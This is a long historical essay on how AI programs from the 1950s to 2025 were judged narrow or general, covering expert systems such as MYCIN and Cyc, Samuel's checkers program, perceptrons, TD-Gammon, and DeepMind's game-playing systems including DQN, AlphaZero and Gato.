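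Dreyfus thought that people deal with ambiguity, and see what matters in a situation, without following explicit rules. If so, adding more rules to a program that solves a toy problem will not make it cope with everyday life. He later applied this to microworlds such as blocks on a table, arguing that they are not small pieces of the everyday world because they lack the background of human purposes and practices that people need to make sense of ordinary situations.

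Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the MIT laboratory where Winograd worked, acknowledged in 1970 that a microworld was a "fairyland" in which almost every statement would be false of the real world, but they thought such models were worth building anyway. This is a reasonable defence, since physicists also began with simplified cases such as slopes without friction. But physicists could add friction back later and keep most of what they had learned. Nobody found a similar way to extend SHRDLU beyond its table. Muehlhauser cites the computer designer Danny Hillis, who found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974. When Hillis returned a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", and the methods didn't seem to work on larger problems.

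Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, but he went too far when he concluded that significant progress must await an entirely different sort of computer. Language models run on digital computers, and they handle ambiguity and context across a huge range of subjects. Dreyfus could reply that they learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. That would defend his criticism of 1960s programs, but not his conclusion about digital computers. The comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon also has a weakness. Everyone already knows that trees don't reach the moon, but researchers usually have to pursue an approach for a while to find out whether it can succeed.

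James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but scorned the work that was supposed to connect them, especially building robots with general abilities. He thought the main obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, which made methods that had looked good on small problems fail on larger ones. He also argued that the successful programs worked largely because people had built their knowledge of a narrow subject into them.

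According to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the report was the basis for ending government support for AI research at all but two British universities. The field as a whole continued, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson dates AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975.

John McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out AI's main subject, the study of intelligent methods for their own sake, whether or not brains use them or industry wants them. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. That is true, but Lighthill was right that they had not solved it. But he was wrong to treat it as such a strong reason to give up on general methods, because better representations can shrink a search enormously, as in the DONALD + GERALD puzzle, and a program may be able to learn such representations.

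McCarthy also complained that much AI work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone programs a computer to do something new and writes a paper saying so, without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. His complaint fits SHRDLU and AM better than most of what Lighthill wrote does.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may mislead himself and others into thinking that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did part of the job of understanding. He also proposed renaming the General Problem Solver the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", and he objected to researchers describing a grander program than the one they had running. Ritchie and Hanna made a similar complaint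 about AM in 1984.

SHRDLU's "goals" pass this test fairly well. Whatever they are called, they determine what the program does next, create smaller tasks and provide the later explanation of why it moved a block. AM's "interestingness" does worse, because it is a number the program calculates using rules Lenat wrote, and those rules only roughly imitate the judgment of mathematical value that the word implies.

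McDermott's test can take away credit that a program got from its vocabulary, but it can't show that the program lacks an ability. To find out whether it does, someone has to try the program on cases its builder did not choose.

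## Expert systems in their time and in memory

Some programs of the 1970s were given cases that their builders had not chosen. The best known is MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections and did about as well as specialists in a blinded test. MYCIN was an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules for one field. By the early 1980s, companies were rushing to build more expert systems.

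The people who built the first expert systems had been saying since about 1970 that a program must specialize to perform well. Yet expert systems are often remembered as programs that people took for general intelligence and later had to admit were narrow. Jiang and colleagues give part of this account when they list Japan's Fifth Generation project among the failed attempts at AGI.

### The case for specializing

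Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, led the Heuristic Programming Project at Stanford. He and his colleagues began its first program, DENDRAL, in 1965. It helped chemists work out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into pieces and weighs them.

Feigenbaum (1977) argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and "only very secondarily" from how general or powerful its reasoning method is. This idea became known as the knowledge principle.

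He supported it with an observation about people that he and two colleagues had published in 1971. Humans are the best general problem solvers we know of, but they are "weak and shallow" outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist too. If people need specialist knowledge to perform like experts, a program with a general method and little knowledge, such as GPS, has little hope of doing so. Programs should therefore be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

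Experts could not just write down their knowledge, because much of it consisted of good guesses and habits they were unaware of. A "knowledge engineer" had to draw it out by going through many cases with them. For PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease, engineers and a specialist in San Francisco extracted 55 rules from 100 cases. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with an expert's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match the team required. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

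Feigenbaum's argument is convincing about expert performance, but the comparison with people overlooks how much ordinary competence human specialists have besides their expertise. The Stanford programs had only the expertise, whereas a chess master who knows no algebra can still learn some, follow a conversation about it, and notice a fire in the room.

### How MYCIN reasoned

Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford built MYCIN, which had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. It asked a doctor questions about a patient and then recommended drugs. If the doctor typed "WHY" in reply to a question, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to use.

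In an example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978), the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. Three rules led to this question:

- **Does the organism need treatment?** It definitely does (1.0) if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is causing significant disease.
- **Is it causing significant disease?** There is strong evidence (0.9) that it is if the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism is not a contaminant.
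- **Is it a contaminant?** There is weak evidence (0.4) that it is if the culture is blood, the organism is of the type called gram-positive, and the laboratory added penicillinase.

MYCIN worked backwards through these rules. To determine whether the organism needed treatment, it first had to establish whether there was significant disease, which depended on contamination. It had no rule for working out what the laboratory had added, so it prompted the user for that information.

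The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose MYCIN assigns a certainty of 1 to the culture having come from a sterile site and 0.8 to the organism not being a contaminant. In a simplified version of the calculation, it multiplies the lower value by the rule's strength of 0.9, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for significant disease.

If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN adds the two certainties and subtracts their product, a formula Lacher illustrates in *Stanford CF Algebra*. This gives 0.72 + 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.86. The rule about treatment has a strength of 1.0, so MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.86 that the organism needs treatment.

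Certainty factors are not probabilities, and the formula for combining them can mislead when many rules apply. Ten pieces of weak evidence, each worth 0.4, combine to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.99, even if all ten are the same clue in different words. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the 1984 retrospective by MYCIN's builders, acknowledged this problem and called their original attempt to justify the numbers by probability theory flawed. The numbers still worked well enough to pick out a handful of likely infections, and whether an expert gave a rule 0.7 or 0.8 made little difference.

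### MYCIN against the specialists

In an early evaluation of MYCIN, the judges knew which advice came from the program, and they disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford received a written summary of each case: five faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The people could consult textbooks and had no time limit.

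The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
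| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. With ten cases, that result is good evidence that it roughly matched the specialists but very weak evidence that it was better. The scores were low partly because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the judges would have done the same, but the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated its choice unacceptable.

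This test was much harder than a printed conversation, but it was still narrow. It covered one disease and began after people had examined the patients and written up their findings.

Doctors never used MYCIN to treat patients on a hospital ward. Its builders had intended to try it there, but they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. Few doctors wanted to type answers to the 50 or 60 questions in a consultation, and the computers that could run the program were too expensive. The builders later said it had been naive to think that good performance would be enough to get doctors to use MYCIN.

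### What companies wanted

The first commercial success was R1, also known as XCON, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year, and was developing 500 more. DuPont would not have needed hundreds of separate programs if it had thought any one of them was generally intelligent.

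Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products, though he calls the evidence mixed. In the collection of forecasts he examined, only three individual predictions of human-level AI were made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The collection may have missed others, since the people who assembled it came from a fairly small circle.

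Senior researchers also tried to keep expectations down. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than a few years, and warned of an "AI Winter" if the public expected too much. The boom was then near its peak, and the term was later used for its collapse.

### Signs of larger hopes

The Fifth Generation project is the best evidence for the familiar story. Japan announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its goals included conversation, translation and understanding pictures, which were much broader abilities than diagnosing infections, and no existing program could do all three. The United States responded with a research consortium called MCC, and Britain restored much of the AI funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

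The project ended in the 1990s with working parallel computers that few people wanted to buy, and without the broad abilities its planners had promised. Those promises described machines the planners hoped to build. They are evidence that governments in the 1980s had ambitions beyond narrow products, but not that anyone thought existing expert systems were general.

The press sometimes blurred this difference. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes opened by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. The rest of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Muehlhauser guesses that the opening was just a hook, and he is probably right, but many readers remember the hook. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, thought that the "flamboyant" terms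 "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had also helped to create unrealistic expectations.

Companies also sold shells, which are expert systems without the rules. The idea came from MYCIN. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts that in 1974 William van Melle replaced MYCIN's medical knowledge with 15 rules from a Pontiac service manual for finding faults in a car horn. The reasoning program still worked, although in places its code used the word "organism" to mean any cause. The team developed the emptied program into EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", and people used it in several areas of medicine, electronics and tax advice. Later vendors described the same idea in grander terms, and the brochure for ART, a commercial product of 1984, announced that it was now possible to program human knowledge and experience into a computer.

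A shell, like GPS, was a general method that someone had to fill in for each subject. The demonstration in the EMYCIN manual has one rule, which recommends a large computer for any company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees. When the user says that Stanford has an inventory problem, the program can't conclude anything because nobody has written a rule about inventory.

MYCIN's builders compared EMYCIN with earlier attempts at a general problem solver and wrote that its generality was "intended to be strongly bounded". It suited problems such as diagnosis, in which the user gathers a fixed set of data once and the program picks explanations from a list prepared in advance. It didn't suit planning or design, and even the part of MYCIN that put together a drug treatment needed special procedures outside the ordinary rules.

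### Brittleness

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognize their own limits. When someone told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, whereas a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. McCarthy wrote that the drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then.

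MYCIN was limited by the kinds of object it could reason about. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, lists ten: the patient, and various kinds of cultures, organisms, drugs and operations. McCarthy pointed out that illness, death, doctors and hospitals were missing. Even patients were barely represented, since each consultation involved only one and the program never compared one patient with another. It would therefore have been difficult to make MYCIN learn from experience.

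Two years later, in his paper on generality, McCarthy added that MYCIN could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, or represent processes over time. It could use the length of a headache as a clue, because that is a single value in a patient's record, but it could not represent an infection spreading while a drug begins to work.

He also gave an example that applies to rule systems in general. A sealed container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and heating a bacterium kills it, so people conclude that heating a sealed can will sterilize it. A typical rule system given the same two facts can't reach that conclusion without a list of the bacteria in the can, because it can only apply its rules to particular, named bacteria.

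Builders can fix an expert system's mistakes by adding rules, but each such rule prevents only a mistake that somebody has thought of. McCarthy once entered into MYCIN that a culture of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, came from a male patient, and the program accepted this. Its builders had already added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, so that it wouldn't ask silly questions, but nothing in the program connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

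McCarthy thought MYCIN could be useful despite its brittleness, writing that it did "reasonably well without common sense" as long as the user had some. In a 1983 draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, he made the same point about useful programs generally, but held that general intelligence requires common sense.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat set out to supply that common sense with Cyc, which he started at MCC in 1984. His team wrote down facts that people know but rarely say, such as that people stop buying things when they die. They planned to enter enough of this knowledge by hand that Cyc could learn the rest by reading.

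Cyc gave the knowledge principle a new purpose. In 1977 Feigenbaum had used the principle to explain why a program should specialize. Ten years later, he and Lenat argued that a program also needs very broad knowledge, so that when its specialist rules fail it can fall back on general facts or on analogies with distant subjects. They were responding directly to the problem of brittleness, and their argument made hand-written knowledge a proposed route to general intelligence.

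Lenat's team had to solve some of the problems that McCarthy had described. A statement such as "people can't fly" has exceptions and is false in some stories, so Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts, and a statement can hold in one but not in another. General-purpose reasoning over so many facts was too slow, so the team added over a thousand specialized reasoning modules. The result is a very large body of formal knowledge with some practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used Cyc to let researchers ask questions about patient records in ordinary English.

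Recent judgments of Cyc differ. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that language models are fluent but unreliable, and that combining them with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of its reasoning, could make them more trustworthy. Yuxi Liu, who published a long history of Cyc in 2025, considers the project a failure as a route to general intelligence. He estimates that it took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to assemble about 30 million statements, and says that Cyc never reached the point where it could keep learning by itself.

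Liu seems right about the original goal. Cyc's ability to explain its conclusions is valuable, but Lenat had expected much more. The company behind Cyc kept most of it private and published few results on standard tests, so outsiders can't easily tell how much all those statements improved its performance.

### Which opinion changed

People hardly changed their minds about how broad expert systems were, because the builders had described them as narrow and most customers bought them for single jobs.

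People doubted from the beginning whether expert systems counted as AI. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 the usual question about DENDRAL was what good chemistry had to do with AI. In 1984, in the middle of the boom, *Fortune* wrote that expert systems had no more claim to "intelligence" than many conventional programs, since they couldn't learn or find patterns in confusing data. By 1997, Korf noted, people saw expert systems as a field separate from AI. The AI effect may have contributed to this, but it can't explain objections that people made before the programs succeeded commercially.

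More importantly, people came to doubt that writing down enough knowledge would produce general intelligence. Cyc was the most thorough test of that idea, and after four decades it had not produced a general system. Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, that a capable program needs a great deal of specific knowledge, has lasted better. Today's language models hold an enormous amount of such knowledge, but they acquired most of it by training on text rather than from rules written by knowledge engineers.

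## Learning programs and the reach of one method

Expert systems contained only the rules that people wrote for them. In the early 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM had begun work on an alternative, a checkers program that improved with practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he compared two ways of building a machine that learns.

Samuel thought that training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment should eventually lead to "general-purpose learning machines", but he expected practical devices to be a long way off. The neural-network pioneer Warren McCulloch had compared the digital computer to a flatworm's nervous system, and Samuel thought random networks did not match even that.

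Alternatively, a researcher could design a program to learn "only certain specific things". Someone would have to reprogram it for each new use, but existing computers could run it. Samuel chose this approach, so he described his program as a narrow learner from the start. But he thought the learning principles he had tested would apply to many other situations.

### How the checkers program learned

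Like the chess programs, Samuel's program used minimax search and an evaluation function that gave a weight to each measure, such as piece advantage. Samuel tried two kinds of learning.

In rote learning, Samuel's program stored the positions it met and their scores. If it searched three moves ahead (counting both players' moves) and reached a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played good openings and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement there would take at least 20 times as many positions.

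In learning by generalization, the program adjusted the weights. After each move, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the score had risen from 4 to 10, for example, the earlier score was probably too low, so the program gave more weight to the measures that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. If the score had fallen, it did the reverse. It used 16 measures at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved least useful. Samuel had to write the list himself because he knew of no satisfactory way for a program to invent its own measures.

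A program that learns by making its early scores agree with later ones can achieve perfect agreement by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel avoided this by fixing the weight of piece advantage by hand. That weight also defined the program's task, since if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to lose its pieces as skilfully as possible.

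Samuel reported that his checkers program could learn to play better than him in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. In one series of 28 games against a copy of itself, it became "a better-than-average player", though it couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one.

### How people came to think checkers was solved

In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom an IBM publication called "one of the nation's foremost players". Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, examined the game in a 1997 book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey's tournament record didn't support IBM's description. Nealey didn't win the Connecticut title until 1966.

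According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. The program later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Samuel called this blunder a masterstroke in his notes, and Nealey wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep".

Nealey won the six-game rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

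These defeats did little to change the program's reputation. Richard Bellman, who had mocked Simon and Newell for their forecasts, wrote in 1965 that it seemed "safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. In 1979 the magazine *Omni* reported that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why the research council had refused him a grant, the official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer had a personal interest in showing that checkers was still unsolved, but the program's results support his view.

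*Solving the Game of Checkers*, published online in 2025 but written before the final proof, separates three meanings of "solved". The public can believe a game is solved, a program can play it better than anyone, or someone can prove the result of perfect play. Samuel's win solved checkers only in the first sense. Chinook took the world title in 1994, and in April 2007 the University of Alberta team announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

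Samuel claimed less for his program than his admirers did. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he described it as "still unable to outplay checker masters". In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that even players below master level had found its weaknesses and led it into positions it played very badly. He called its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had much merit.

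### The perceptron's rise and fall

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory took the approach that Samuel had considered impractical. His perceptron had a grid of light sensors with random connections to a layer of "association units", which sent signals to a response unit. To train it, a person showed it squares and circles and forced the correct response to each. This strengthened the association units that were active at that moment.

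Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that, with 100 association units for each response and 100 examples of each shape, the machine would correctly classify shapes it had already seen 92% of the time and new ones 85% of the time. This was real but limited generalization. He reported that computer simulations had confirmed his main predictions.

In the same article, Rosenblatt promised a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". A few pages later, he admitted that the first version he developed could not form meaningful classes by itself. Without a trainer, it eventually gave the same response to everything.

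In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded the project, presented the perceptron to the press. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right 97 times out of 100. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, not by their shape. It would have failed to tell squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared on either side at random.

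Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But in 1959 he himself had called the perceptron the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Olazaran objects to the usual story that such exaggeration justified the attacks on neural networks, because Rosenblatt also wrote openly and repeatedly about the perceptron's limits. Readers who saw only the newspapers would have known little about them.

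A small example shows the most famous limit. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it switches on only when both inputs are 1.

No choice of weights will make the unit switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. For the unit to stay off when both inputs are off, its threshold must be at least zero. For it to switch on when just one input is on, each weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed it as well, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

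One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5:

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 1 and 0 | off | 1 | on |
| 0 and 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1 and 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

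Researchers already knew that extra layers would help neural networks, but they had no good way to train those layers. By the mid-1960s some had given up, including the neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute, which turned to robotics and built Shakey.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on perceptrons with one trainable layer. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points on a grid is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs some units with more and more connections as the grid gets larger. These requirements defeat the purpose of combining many simple, local observations.

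Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see such things either, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker one of it as a general-purpose machine, because people can count the dots if they need to.

Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof about networks with more trainable layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said it was important to find out whether they were right. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed.

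In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert said that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about surprising things perceptrons could do. He denied that he and Minsky had thought of their work as killing neural networks, but admitted "some hostility" behind it, partly because they thought the approach was wasting research money. He blamed the reaction to the book on AI's habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence. Because the field judged each mechanism as a whole, people took a proof that one couldn't do certain things as a judgment against everything related to it.

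Olazaran argues that the dispute ended because one side had more allies and resources, and that its technical superiority was a result of winning, not the cause. A later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), links the official verdict to the rise of symbolic AI, which worked with explicit symbols and rules and needed to establish itself. This explains why people accepted a guess about larger networks as if it were a result. But the theorems were still correct, and the failure to train larger networks had discouraged researchers before the book came out.

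The guess turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a successful way of training networks with hidden layers. It works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s but met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks.

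Papert noted that one of the new networks needed 2,232 training cycles to learn the two-input problem in the table, and he called the story of powerful new mechanisms "seriously exaggerated". The training was slow, but he underestimated what it could achieve. Descendants of these networks now play games, recognize images and produce text. The perceptron, once seen as a rival to the human brain and later as a dead end, was the ancestor of the most general AI systems yet built.

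### TD-Gammon and the help it got from backgammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined self-play, which Samuel had used, with a network that had hidden units. His program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated chance of winning from position s, s′ is the next position, and α is a small number that sets how fast the program learns. If the program estimates a 50% chance of winning and then a 60% chance one move later, an α of 0.1 raises the first estimate to 51%. When the game ends, the actual result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, replaces V(s′).

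Backgammon has too many positions for a table of estimates, so TD-Gammon adjusted the weights of its network to improve its estimates. The method is closely related to Samuel's. He had worried that a program could learn to give every position the same score, but TD-Gammon avoided this because it learned from the actual results of games, and a program with identical scores would be wrong whenever a game ended.

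Tesauro's network began by playing more or less at random and eventually surpassed one he had trained on expert play. He added some hand-designed features to a later version, which played at the level of the world's best players.

*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) cast doubt on what had looked like strong evidence for a general learning method. Pollack and Blair got surprisingly good results from a much cruder method that used neither temporal-difference learning nor backpropagation. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play each other. If the copy won, they changed the weights of the original.

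Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon's success owed more to self-play and the dynamics of backgammon than to Tesauro's learning method. They also noted that the method had not produced similar breakthroughs in other games. Dice may be part of the reason. In a game without chance, two copies of a program can keep repeating the same few lines of play and never learn how bad those lines are, but dice keep forcing them into new positions.

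In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro replied that Pollack and Blair's network was much weaker than the ones he had built in 1992. He tested his old networks against the same benchmark program and suggested that their cruder method had learned only the simpler, linear part of good play.

Tesauro's reply shows that the learning method mattered, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. If even a crude method can learn to play backgammon fairly well, success at backgammon is weak evidence that a better method will work elsewhere. The only way to find out is to try that method on other games.

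### One method for many games

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026; preface dated 2020), researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013. That year DeepMind's network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

In 2015, DeepMind published results for 49 Atari games. Its program, DQN, received the last few screens and the score, and estimated how many future points each joystick action would bring. It improved these estimates with a variant of the temporal-difference update. DeepMind trained it from scratch for each game.

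DQN reached at least 75% of a professional human tester's score, measured from the level of random play, on 29 of the 49 games. Its results varied enormously:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 |

DQN could be applied to every Atari game, but it succeeded at only some. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and nearly every good shot earns points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid dangers before earning any points. DQN explored mostly by trying random actions, so in that game it hardly ever found a reward to learn from.

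AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, was more specialized. DeepMind trained it on records of human Go games, then improved it by having it play against itself. It combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of examining every move. Plaat notes that experts had expected programs to take at least another ten years to reach even grandmaster level.

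AlphaZero learned without human games. For each position, its network suggested moves and estimated the result, and a search used these to choose a better move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner, so each round of self-play gave the next a better starting point. This worked in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), which have no dice. Pollack and Blair had been right about the lack of breakthroughs in the 1990s, but self-play did not need backgammon's special advantages.

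Gato, from 2022, had one network for everything. DeepMind trained it to imitate recorded behaviour, mostly by specialist programs, on 604 tasks that included playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The three systems shared different things across tasks:

| System | Same for all tasks | Separate for each task | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | Network design, learning method, settings | All the trained weights | Passed the 75% mark on 29 of 49 Atari games |
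| AlphaZero | Learning method, search, general network design | Rules, board encoding, all the trained weights | Chess: 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against the program Stockfish. Shogi: won 91% of games against the program Elmo. Go: won 61% against an earlier DeepMind program |
| Gato | One set of trained weights | The recorded examples it learned from | At least half the expert score on over 450 of 604 tasks |

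Gato's breadth made it weaker at Atari games. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 of them, while a version that DeepMind trained only on Atari did so on 44. Gato also depended on other programs to master most of its tasks first. Once trained, it could do far more kinds of task than AlphaZero, but its training method was worse at discovering how to play.

The method, the training run and the trained system can therefore differ in how general they are. AlphaZero's method was fairly general, because it worked for several board games with known rules. Each training run covered one game and produced a narrow player. In 2017, a person who called AlphaZero general could have been right about the method, and a person who called it narrow could have been right about the chess player it produced. With Gato, both the training run and the trained system were broad.

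### Altered games and unusual opponents

A score in a familiar game doesn't show how well a system will play if the game changes slightly. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious used a later DeepMind method to train a network to play Breakout, then moved the paddle a little closer to the bricks. A person would adjust within seconds, but the network's score fell sharply. The Vicarious team was promoting a rival method that handled the changes better, so it had a reason to choose changes that favored its own system.

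Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg found the same weakness in 2019 while testing a different method. When they changed only Breakout's appearance, for example by adding lines to the background, a trained network failed completely. Training it further on the altered game took longer than training a new network from scratch, because what it had learned was tied too closely to the original images.

Given a little extra training on a few tasks that DeepMind had held back earlier, Gato often learned faster than a network trained from scratch. But it had no such advantage in the Atari game Boxing, so its training on other Atari games had not given it a general ability to learn new ones.

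Even within one game, a program's competence can have large gaps. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaZero's. Their best attacking program won over 97% of its games against KataGo, although it lost to ordinary amateurs. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's encircling ring. KataGo often did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

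Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but in 2024 many of the same researchers found new attacks that beat the improved versions. Samuel's opponents had found similar weak spots in his checkers program decades earlier.

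KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, but these defeats show that a program can be superhuman on average without being reliable in every position. KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its opponent had the same weakness, so training was unlikely to expose it.

### What game-playing agents do now

Newer agents often start with a language model, which supplies knowledge from outside the game. In November 2025 DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, which uses its Gemini model to play 3D video games. SIMA 2 takes the screen image as input, controls the game with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. It can carry out some tasks in games it never trained on, which DQN and AlphaZero could not do. DeepMind said SIMA 2 still had trouble with very long tasks and retained only a short stretch of play in memory.

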